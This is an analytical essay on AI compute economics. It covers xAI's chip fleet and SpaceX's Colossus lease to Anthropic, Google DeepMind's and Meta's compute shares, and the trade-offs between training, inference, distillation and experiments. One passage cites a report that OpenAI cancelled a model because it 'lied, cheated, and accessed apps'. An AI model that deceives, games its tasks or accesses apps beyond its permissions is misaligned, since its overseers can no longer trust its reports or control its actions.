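If xAI's fleet grew by a constant percentage each month, from between 100,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 615,000 at the end, it supplied 2.5 to 2.9 billion chip-hours that year. Grok 4 would then have used 9 to 19% of them, a larger share than the 6% of OpenAI's total 2024 compute spending that went to GPT-4.5. If Grok 4 was built on Grok 3's base model, though, its pre-training was finished by February 2025 and much of it took place in 2024. Reinforcement learning alone, at 216 million chip-hours, would have been 7 to 9% of the 2025 total.

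One would expect xAI's share to be higher than OpenAI's, because xAI had far fewer users to serve. SpaceX reports that about 89 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of 2025, while OpenAI had around a billion users.

The capital spending figure is much less useful for 2026, because by the third quarter other developers were using a large part of SpaceX's computing capacity. SpaceX's AI segment spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives $16.4 billion for the third, which is more than the segment spent in all of 2025.

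### The lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The agreement soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus with those Anthropic disclosed four months later, after the two companies had amended the deal:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
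|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Total over the full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The totals assume that neither company cancels. Under the June terms, either could have left by early November, after six months and at most $7.5 billion of rent, about a sixth of the headline amount. Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had proposed the short term. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes the reason as "we might need the compute back".

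SpaceX may have had less use for Colossus 1 than that remark suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had delays connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers, and that the sites' chips didn't match. Those problems would make it hard to spread one training run over several sites, but they matter less to a tenant that can use Colossus 1 by itself, for instance to serve customers.

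The June rent was high, at $5.27 per GPU-hour for about 325,000 GPUs, but some of them were much faster than an H100. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs beyond Colossus 1 were Blackwell chips with 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, the lease covered about 560,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $3 an hour each. That is about 50% more than the $2 Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Epoch AI suspected in May that Anthropic was paying a large premium, though rents were rising everywhere that year.

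Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure that almost certainly excludes the chips. Some commentators concluded that the site had cost SpaceX almost nothing, and the Morningstar article concludes that Anthropic's rent would pay back the company's investment in AI infrastructure in under a month. At Colossus 1, $7 billion of hardware on a site of about 300 megawatts comes to $23 million per megawatt. Even if all the rent were for Colossus 1, it would take more than five months to cover that hardware, which is still a very fast payback for equipment that should last at least four years.

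### What a run costs when the chips could earn rent

The opportunity cost of a training run is the value of the best alternative use of the chips. For a developer that owns its chips, the obvious alternative is to rent them out. The money spent on the hardware is gone either way, so it doesn't measure what the developer gives up by training.

If SpaceX had repeated Grok 4's run in the summer of 2026, it would have used 468 million H100-equivalent hours. At $1.00 an hour for hardware and about $0.16 for electricity, the run's amortized cost would have been $0.54 billion. Anthropic would have paid $1.4 billion to rent the same computing at $3 an hour. Assuming the rent includes electricity, SpaceX would have had to buy the electricity either way, so the run would have cost it the full $1.4 billion in lost income, 2.6 times the amortized cost.

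The gap was smaller for the original run in 2025. H100s rented for about $2 an hour, so xAI gave up at most $0.94 billion in rent, less than twice the amortized cost including electricity. It gave up that much only if a tenant would have rented all 200,000 chips at the market price, which is far from certain. Offering that many chips might have pushed the price down.

The right price for an idle chip isn't always $3 an hour, even in 2026. A tenant that signs for three years wouldn't pay the same rate for a 98-day gap between training runs, though a customer desperate for capacity might pay more. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left, because computing was so scarce. SpaceX was arguing that it shouldn't have to publish the contracts, so the claim deserves some caution, but Google did sign a similar lease. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is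 Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Google pays roughly $800 million a month.

SpaceX can't train on chips it rents out, so the opportunity cost of the lease is the value of the model it could have made with them. If Colossus 1 really was awkward to use for Grok, that cost was low at first. It rises if Grok 5 or its successor needs more chips than SpaceX has kept. Under the October terms, SpaceX can't recover any of the leased capacity before early April 2027 unless Anthropic agrees.

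Pricing the whole fleet's work at forgone rent still gives Grok 4 a share of 9 to 19%. The percentage rises only when forgone rent is divided by capital spending. At $3 an hour, Grok 4 would then appear to have taken 6 to 11% of the AI segment's 2025 capital spending, instead of 2 to 4%.

Rental income can still change how many chips a company is willing to use for training. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. According to the New York Times report, Musk told employees that the most important measure is how much money each chip earns. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, adds that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for "wasting GPUs". An experiment that leaves a thousand H100s idle for a day wastes about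 $24,000 at the amortized hardware cost, but $72,000 at the rent Anthropic was paying.

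## Google and Meta: how much company-wide spending reaches the AI lab

At the end of 2025, Google owned AI chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s and Meta about 2.3 million, while OpenAI rented the equivalent of 1.7 million. But neither Google nor Meta is mainly an AI developer. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, and both use large numbers of chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Dividing a training run's cost by the whole company's capital spending therefore gives a very small percentage, which mostly reflects how large the rest of the business is.

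### Google DeepMind's part of the chips

Google DeepMind is the division that develops the Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates its computing, including the chips that run Gemini for users, by starting with everything Google owns:

| Step | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chips Google owned (three-quarters of them its own TPUs) | 4.98 million |
| Chips already installed and running (69%) | 3.42 million |
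| Google Cloud's half of the running chips | 1.71 million, of which 0.60 million ran DeepMind's models |
| The other half | 1.71 million, of which 0.97 million went to DeepMind |
| DeepMind's total | 1.58 million |

The figures in the two rows for the halves are Epoch AI's total multiplied by its middle percentages. Nearly a third of the chips weren't running yet because installation takes weeks or months and Google was buying chips very quickly.

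Removing the whole Cloud half would be wrong, because Google Cloud sells businesses the use of Gemini as well as renting chips to companies such as Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks selling Gemini to businesses probably needed fewer than 1 million H100-equivalents, since Anthropic sold more to businesses than Google did and probably needed fewer than a million for all its inference.

The other half has to cover search, advertising, YouTube recommendations, maps, translation and self-driving cars, as well as DeepMind's research and the free Gemini app. Google doesn't publish how it divides this half. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 57% of it, with a 90% range of 40 to 81%, and says the figure involves "significant guesswork". DeepMind's share of all Google's running chips could be from 32 to 67%, or 1.0 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about three times as much computing power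 as OpenAI rented, but it isn't clear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more to use.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. The total also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. It was nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development expenses, and DeepMind pays less than OpenAI for each chip-hour. Epoch AI therefore takes the figure as weak, independent evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100-equivalents for research by the end of the year.

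SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that Cloud gets half, because it would leave only 10% for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else outside Cloud. Epoch AI's estimate seems more plausible, though the two sources may be measuring different things.

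### What Alphabet's capital spending buys

Alphabet's capital spending was $91.4 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The vast majority went on technical infrastructure, about 60% of it on servers and 40% on data centers and network equipment. If capital spending was divided in the same way as the chips in operation, 46% of it, or $42 billion, was for DeepMind. The true figure could be from $29 billion to $61 billion.

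Even DeepMind's $42 billion share of Alphabet's capital spending is a poor denominator for the cost of a training run, because it pays for years of future computing and includes chips for serving users. If DeepMind had trained a model for $400 million, the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, the run would have been 0.4% of Alphabet's capital spending and 1% of DeepMind's share. If half of the $16.8 billion for shared research went on computing, the same run would be about 5% of research compute. The 5% is the figure to compare with GPT-4.5's 8% at OpenAI.

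Alphabet's depreciation shows how far its purchases have outpaced the computing it uses. Depreciation was $21.1 billion in 2025, or 23% of capital spending. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to 16%, with $8.4 billion of depreciation against $51.4 billion of purchases (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A training run that accounted for a twentieth of the year's depreciation would have cost about 1.2% of capital spending in 2025. The same run would cost 0.8% at the later ratio.

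Alphabet plans $195–205 billion of capital spending in 2026, including the amounts in Rijo's quarterly figures. In the earnings call, it said the year's investment in AI computing would support DeepMind's frontier models, Google's consumer and advertising services, Cloud customers, and newer businesses such as the self-driving company Waymo, but it didn't give an amount for each.

Some of Google's capital spending buys computing for DeepMind's competitors. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, and Meta agreed in 2025 to spend $10 billion on Google's cloud over six years. Google also sells TPU systems. It presumably records these as inventory until the sale, which would keep them out of capital spending. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but the company didn't explain the increase.

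### Meta's recommendation systems and its AI lab

Meta Superintelligence Labs develops Meta's frontier models. Within the company, the lab competes for chips mainly with the recommendation systems that select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. These are also large neural networks, which Meta trains on thousands of GPUs. Meta credits them with much of the growth in its advertising business, which brings in more than $200 billion a year, so it has a strong reason to give them new hardware.

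Epoch AI estimates that 1.7 million of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents Meta owned at the end of 2025 were running. It assigns about half of those to Meta's AI lab and adds roughly 90,000 that Meta may have rented, for a total of about 1 million (90% range: 0.6 to 1.6 million). A year earlier, the lab had around 250,000.

The evidence for an even split is thin. In mid-2025, industry analysts mentioned in passing on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes to the lab about half of the computing Meta added that year.

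Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its "core business" and not to generative AI, so it planned to spend less than half on generative AI. This doesn't show how Meta divided its AI chips, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. In Epoch AI's example, 30% of capital spending is unrelated to AI. If recommendation systems took another 21%, the core business would account for 51%. Generative AI would get the remaining 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending.

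The plan changed during the year. Meta hired many well-known researchers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI thinks Meta may since have shifted more of its computing to frontier models. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta is also moving investment from its virtual reality business to AI. Meta expects capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, almost twice as much as in 2025.

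Rented chips could add more to the lab's computing than a change in the internal split. If the lab's share of Meta's running chips had risen from 52% to 70%, the lab would have gained about 310,000 H100-equivalents. The cloud contracts Meta signed in 2025 with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius will total roughly $7–8 billion a year once fully active. At the $1.34 per hour that Epoch AI assumes for such contracts, that would pay for about 640,000 H100-equivalents. However, one of the contracts is unconfirmed and of unknown length, and little of the capacity was available at the start of 2026. CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was then paying CoreWeave at most a third of the full yearly rate.

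If Meta accounts for these contracts as services, a training run on the rented chips could cost it a lot without using any of the equipment counted in its capital spending.

### Llama 3.1 405B against Meta's spending in 2024

Meta is one of the few large companies to have published the chip-hours behind a leading model. Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, took about 31 million H100-hours. Epoch AI reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s and about twice as many operations as OpenAI used for GPT-4. On that many chips, 31 million hours is 80 days of continuous work. Meta's capital spending in 2024 was about $39 billion. At $2 per chip-hour:

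31 million × $2 = $62 million

$62 million ÷ $39 billion ≈ 0.16%

The $2 per hour is a rental price, but Meta owned its chips. At an amortized hardware cost of $1.00 per hour, the same as for xAI's H100s, the run cost $31 million, or 0.08% of Meta's capital spending. The share would stay under 1% even if the estimate of hours were far too low. If Meta had used all 16,000 chips for this one model throughout 2024, renting them would have cost $280 million, or 0.7% of capital spending.

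The same run looks quite different when the denominator is computing:

| Denominator | Share taken by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| All capital spending in 2024, with the run at amortized cost | 0.08% |
| The AI lab's part of that spending, if it was 45% | 0.18% |
| A year of chip-hours on all Meta's running AI chips | about 1% |
| A year of chip-hours on the lab's chips | about 2% |

The 45% is Epoch AI's middle estimate of the lab's share of Meta's AI computing in 2024. The last two rows assume that the number of running chips tripled during the year, ending at 562,000 H100-equivalents for the company and 248,000 for the lab. Epoch AI's range for the lab is wide, so the 2% could be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

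Excluding the recommendation systems only about doubles the percentage. Measuring chip-hours instead of capital spending changes it more, because much of the $39 billion went to buildings, ordinary servers, and chips that arrived late in the year or would work for several more years.

Llama 3.1 405B was also fairly cheap to train, at less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's rental price. But even a $400 million run would have been only 1% of Meta's capital spending in 2024, while GPT-4.5 accounted for 6% of what OpenAI spent on computing that year.

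### Muse and Gemini 4 in 2026

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which Gerut describes as its first frontier model. Google's current model is Gemini 4. Even without an estimate of the operations used to train either model, the companies' spending and the size of their labs limit the share of capital spending that could have gone to it.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. A 90-day run on that many chips uses 540 million chip-hours and, at $1.00 per chip-hour, has a hardware cost of $0.54 billion. If Muse Wonder used the same number of chip-hours, its hardware cost was equal to about 0.4% of Meta's capital spending in 2026. The same run for Gemini 4 would equal 0.3% of Alphabet's.

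A run that took 5% of the year's capital spending would use $7 billion at Meta and $10 billion at Alphabet, or 7 and 10 billion chip-hours at the same price. Meta's lab would need every chip it had at the end of 2025 for about 290 days, with nothing left for experiments or users, and DeepMind would need all of its chips for about 260 days. Both labs have probably grown a lot since then, which would shorten those times, but a run on anything like this scale is still very unlikely. A generous guess for each model is 1% of the year's capital spending, which would be two to four times the hardware cost of the Astra-sized run.

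### Borrowing chips from the rest of the company

A company with many businesses might be able to concentrate its chips on one model for a few months. OpenAI has to take the chips for a large run from its own experiments or users, whereas Google could take them from search or advertising without disrupting DeepMind's research. An estimate based on DeepMind's usual share of Google's chips would then understate the largest run Google could carry out.

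Google moves chips between uses. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said at a conference that internal work runs mostly on TPUs and that "moving that capacity to where it's needed" is incredibly important (Alphabet, 2026). She was talking about efficiency in general and didn't mention training runs.

The table shows how borrowing could affect a 90-day training run on the chips Google had in operation at the end of 2025. It uses a rate of $1.00 per chip-hour, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks Google pays.

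| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Cost | Share of 2025 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of DeepMind's | 0.40 million | $0.9 billion | 0.9% |
| The same, plus half of those in search, advertising and other internal uses | 0.76 million | $1.6 billion | 1.8% |
| All of DeepMind's | 1.58 million | $3.4 billion | 3.7% |
| Every running chip Google owned | 3.42 million | $7.4 billion | 8.1% |

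In the second row, the run is nearly twice as large as in the first, and DeepMind still has three-quarters of its chips for other work. At 40% utilization, the run would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, three times as many as GPT-6 Astra's run under the same assumptions. The argument is therefore right that Google could use far more computing power for a run than DeepMind normally would. But that run still costs less than 2% of capital spending. Even if Google shut down search, YouTube and its cloud business for three months, as in the last row, the run would cost less than 10%.

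In practice, Google would struggle to borrow that many chips. The chips that serve users are probably spread over many sites, so they would be more useful for generating rollouts than for pre-training. Meta would also have to make a single run across its whole fleet work on both AMD chips, which provide about a fifth of its AI computing capacity, and Nvidia chips, which provide the rest.

Borrowing chips from the rest of the company also reduces revenue. At the end of 2025, Google Cloud had a $240 billion backlog of orders and more demand than it could supply. Taking 500,000 H100-equivalents from its customers for 90 days would lose Google about $3 billion, at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour per H100. Half of the chips used for Meta's recommendation systems would have cost about $1.2 billion to rent for 90 days at 2025 contract prices. Meta earns at least $50 billion from advertising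 in that time. If weaker recommendations reduced that by more than about 2%, renting extra chips would cost Meta less than borrowing its own.

Both companies have rented computing capacity. Meta has signed cloud contracts, and Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, for $920 million a month according to Epoch AI. Those GPUs amount to roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of what Google had running at the end of 2025. Google seems to have had few chips to spare, since it would otherwise have little reason to pay $11 billion a year for someone else's. It may need the rented GPUs for Cloud customers and not for DeepMind.

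Meta's record also suggests that companies with many AI chips rarely use nearly as many as they could for a single training run. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, about 15% of its AI computing at the time. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips. That was about a third of the cluster, so Meta had no need to borrow chips from its recommendation systems.

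## When one giant run pays better than many smaller ones

By the central estimates above, no developer used more than about a fifth of its computing for the year on its largest run, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each used well under a tenth. Each company could have trained a bigger model by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much more useful the bigger model would have been, how long people would have used it, and what else the company could have done with the chips.

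### The case for one large model

A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, so that twice the computing can produce more than twice the output. Its model of output is:

output = constant × I × T^c

T is the compute used to train the model, I is the compute used to run it, and c measures how much training improves the work done per unit of inference. Doubling I allows twice as many copies to run, so output doubles. If c is 1, doubling T also doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1 but is very unsure.

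Suppose a developer has ten units of training compute and a fixed number of chips for inference. It can train one model with all ten units, or ten models with one unit each. With c = 1, the single model produces ten times as much as the ten models together. With c = 0.5, it still produces about three times as much.

The example assumes that one model can do the jobs of all ten. The formula also has an upper limit, because beyond some amount of training a model gets no better at a given task. A chatbot that already answers simple delivery questions correctly gains nothing from a run ten times larger.

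The developer with the most capable model may also win much of the market. Suppose two developers compete for $10 billion of yearly sales. If the better model wins 80% of them, moving from second place to first is worth $6 billion a year, several times the likely cost of GPT-6 Astra's run. If it wins only 55%, the move is worth $1 billion a year. The lead could also last. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

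### The case for spreading

Each further improvement from scale costs more than the last. Researchers measure pre-training by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In the standard formula, given by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, loss has a floor that no model can get below. The excess over that floor shrinks as a power of compute:

excess loss = constant ÷ C^a

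For example, if a is 0.15, increasing the size of a run from $100 million to $1 billion removes 29% of the excess loss. Increasing it again to $10 billion removes 29% of what is left, or 21% of the original excess loss.

A small fall in loss can still be worth a lot if it lets the model finish jobs it used to fail, so the formula alone can't show whether a giant run is worth the money. The biggest recent runs give some evidence. OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5, and Transformer reports that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. In both cases competitors seem to have had better training methods, so the examples show that size can't make up for weaker methods, though it may still help.

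Different products may need different models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, argue that a model that may make hundreds of attempts at each hard research problem should be trained differently from a chatbot that answers everyday questions immediately. But a wide range of products doesn't always require many large runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, which comes in two sizes, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one. The two base models took 92% of the GPU-hours in the final runs. Turning the larger base into an ordinary chat model added less than 1% to its GPU-hours, while training the smaller base took 22% as many GPU-hours as training the larger one. Adding a product therefore takes little extra compute if it can share an existing base, but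 much more if it needs a model of a different size.

Putting everything into one run is also risky. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the launch was planned for October, only a month after GPT-6 Astra's. The short gap suggests that the two shared a base model. If so, OpenAI lost much less than the cost of a full run.

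A developer that relies on a single run with a 20% chance of failing gets no new model one time in five. If it instead does two half-sized runs, each with the same 20% risk, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 4%. The benefit is smaller if both runs use the same flawed method. Epoch AI also suggests that the leading companies may stick to proven methods because a failed experiment costs much more when runs are large.

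Models also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects capabilities that first appear in leading models to be widely available in less than a year. A $1 billion run has to earn $83 million a month above its serving costs to pay for itself in a year, or $167 million a month if a better model replaces it after six months. A growing developer that waits can also do the same run with a smaller share of its computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, so a run that needed half of it at the start of the year would have needed about a ninth at the end.

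### Ways to trade training for inference

A developer can often reach the same quality by spending more on training and less on running the model, or the reverse.

Training a smaller model for longer saves compute at inference, because the compute needed for each token is proportional to the number of parameters. For a fixed training budget, the lowest loss comes from balancing parameters and data, often at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers call it overtraining when they go well beyond that ratio. An overtrained model takes more compute to train than a balanced one of the same quality. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that a fair estimate of the savings has to compare models of equal quality.

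According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, overtraining can cut inference costs about fivefold but takes about 16 times as much training compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the models it tested were very small. It also found that the usual formula overestimates the benefit of extra data at such high ratios.

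Repeated sampling works in the opposite direction. The model tries a task several times, and a test or another model picks out a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and a model half its size succeeds on 7%. The smaller model can make 20 attempts with the compute the larger one needs for 10. It would succeed at least once 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the larger model. When answers are easy to check, as with programs that have to pass a test, Epoch AI thinks developers could cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but only by using up to a million times as much compute for inference. When answers are hard to check, they could cut training compute by at most a factor of about 10, using up to about 28 times as much for inference.

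Repeated sampling and overtraining work well together. Roberts and colleagues trained or collected 106 models and looked for the best use of a given training budget when the compute for repeated attempts also counts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Their largest model had only 901 million parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not hold for leading models.

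Longer reasoning before an answer also substitutes inference compute for training compute, and each extra token uses more inference compute. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much inference compute this method needs to replace a given amount of training compute. Reasoning models also need extra training, including the rollouts described earlier, which adds back some of the training compute saved.

### Distillation

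In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". The teacher provides a probability for every possible next token, which contains more information than the single actual next token used in ordinary pre-training. Developers also use a looser form, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written.

Suppose a student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens, while its teacher has 100 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter for each token in training and 2 in running a model, the approximate costs are:

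| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² | 6 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher on the student's data | 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 2 × 10²³ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Training the teacher takes 20 times as much compute as training the student. If the developer sells access to the teacher anyway, only the first two rows of the table are extra compute. If it needs 20 students, the teacher's training compute, spread across them, adds 6 × 10²² FLOP to each.

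*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) tested this trade-off on models with up to 12.6 billion parameters. When the teacher's training was counted, a single distilled student was always worse than a model trained ordinarily with the same total compute. Distillation was better if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students.

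A larger teacher can even make the student worse, because the student can't imitate it well. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute needed to produce one student, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. So distillation strengthens the case for a giant run only if the developer can also sell the giant model or use it to train many students.

Distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs, can keep more of its ability on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with models distilled from it. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on difficult science questions, against 71.5%. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models often do well on particular tests and less well in general. However, people who compared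 answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

Rivals can distill the large model too. If they buy access to it and train on its answers, the developer pays for the whole run but keeps only part of the benefit.

### The best split between training and inference

Epoch AI used the possibility of such trades to work out how much a developer should spend on each activity. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for running the model over its commercial life. Suppose that multiplying T by 10^β lets the developer divide I by 10^α without making the answers worse. Writing c for α ÷ β, all the combinations that give the same quality satisfy:

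I × T^c = k

where k is a constant. The total cost is therefore:

T + k ÷ T^c

More training is worthwhile as long as an extra unit of it saves more than one unit of inference. The saving from one extra unit is c × k ÷ T^(c+1), which equals c × I ÷ T. The total is lowest when this saving is exactly one:

c × I ÷ T = 1, so T = c × I

Training should then take c ÷ (1 + c) of the total, or α ÷ (α + β). If training and inference trade one for one, c is 1 and each should take half.

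In Epoch AI's simplest example, a developer spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If c is 1, it can get the same quality by spending 10 on each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. If c is 2, the best way to divide 300 units is 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer that starts with 150 on each could increase training by 26%, cut inference by 37%, and get the same quality for 283 units. Making the same change from the 200–100 split would raise the total to 315.

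The result doesn't depend much on the exchange rate. Overtraining at the limits given above has a c of about 0.6, so training should take 37% of the total. One activity would cost ten times as much as the other only if c were 10 or 0.1, and Epoch AI found no evidence for such extreme values.

OpenAI's token counts seemed to fit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training costs about three times as much per token as inference:

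10 trillion × 3 = 30 trillion

Inference therefore cost about 1.2 times as much per year as training. This comparison is rough because it assumes that OpenAI trained one model a year and that this model was the same size as the models it served.

By the same derivation, starting from an even split with c = 1, ten times as much demand for a model justifies about 3.2 times as much training. If a better model will replace the current one after six months instead of a year, the best training budget falls by about 29%.

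In 2025 research took about half of all compute at OpenAI and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 60% at Anthropic. However, most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $0.5 billion, while its inference cost at least $1.8 billion. If the formula applies only to final runs, c would have been about 0.28. In that case, either the nearly even split between research and other compute is partly a coincidence, or experiments serve part of the purpose that the formula assigns to training.

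Several of Epoch AI's assumptions could also fail:

- The trade may run out. Once a developer has used every known way to save on inference, demand can keep growing and inference can become most of the cost.
- The developer has to choose the size of a run before it knows how many people will use the model. If few do, it will have spent too much on training.
- A unit of training and a unit of inference may cost different amounts. Inference depends more on how fast chips read memory, and much of it happens later, when computing is cheaper.
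- Quality may not be interchangeable. If a small model can't solve a problem however many attempts it makes, no amount of inference will replace a larger training run.

### Experiments and the final run

Experiments can stand in for part of a final run too. If they lead to a method that needs half as many operations, the same run produces a model as good as one trained with twice the compute. Researchers call the result effective compute. For illustration, suppose:

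effective compute = R^b × F

R is spending on experiments, F is spending on the final run, and b measures the return to experiments. With a fixed budget, the developer should keep moving money toward whichever use raises effective compute more per dollar. One more dollar raises it by b ÷ R in proportional terms if it goes to experiments, and by 1 ÷ F if it goes to the final run. At the best split, the two are equal:

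b ÷ R = 1 ÷ F, so R = b × F

The developer should spend b dollars on experiments for every dollar it spends on the final run, so the run's share of their combined spending is 1 ÷ (1 + b).

| Return to experiments (b) | Best share for the final run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |

The illustration is a special case of a general rule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The paper adds that even if companies make mistakes, the shares still show what they believe about each input's value.

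The final runs at OpenAI took about 10% of research compute, so this account would require b to be 9. Doubling the experiments would then multiply effective compute by 2⁹, or 512, with no change in the final run. Progress has been far slower. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of progress for large models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments grew at the same rate as the chips and caused all of the progress, b would be between 0.8 and 1.9, and the final run should take 34 to 57% of research compute.

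Even that range for b is probably too high, because some of the progress came from researchers' work. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fitted a simple formula to five decades of AI research and found that doubling computing power raised research output by about 15%, compared with 74% for doubling labor. Research output isn't the same as effective compute, so these percentages can't replace b, but they make a value of 9 even less believable.

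No published study measures b directly. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing can replace researchers, using 27 yearly observations from four companies. The two appeared to be good substitutes in one version of their model, but in the other, companies appeared to need both in nearly fixed proportions. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on the leaked OpenAI figures for 2024. If Epoch AI is right that most of the "training" in those figures was experiments, this assumption is badly wrong.

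### What could explain so many experiments

The illustration's most important gap is that it ignores how experiments also help later models. The rule of spending b dollars on experiments for each dollar of the final run should apply to the total cost of all the runs that benefit. If b is 1 and five runs of equal cost use the same research, the runs together take half of the budget and each takes 10%.

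Growth has an even stronger effect. Suppose each model benefits equally from research done in its own year and the two years before, so that a year's experiments contribute b ÷ 3 to each of three models. If spending on final runs triples every year, those models cost F, 3F and 9F:

R = (b ÷ 3) × (F + 3F + 9F) ≈ 4.3 × b × F

This year's run then takes 19% of research compute if b is 1, and 11% if b is 1.9. Ordinary returns to research could therefore produce something close to OpenAI's 10%. But the calculation depends on rapid growth. If spending on final runs only doubles each year, the shares rise to 30% and 18%. The calculation also leaves out the risk that competitors copy the methods, which would make long-term research less attractive.

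Developers also run so many experiments because they don't know in advance which ideas will work on a large model. Willison (2025) quotes a first-hand account of OpenAI in which most ideas start as small experiments and the promising ones go into a bigger run. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with the company's research chief, Mark Chen, mentions ranking about 300 internal projects. If each of 300 projects had one test at 3% of the final run's size, the tests would cost nine times as much as the run, and the run would account for 10% of the combined cost.

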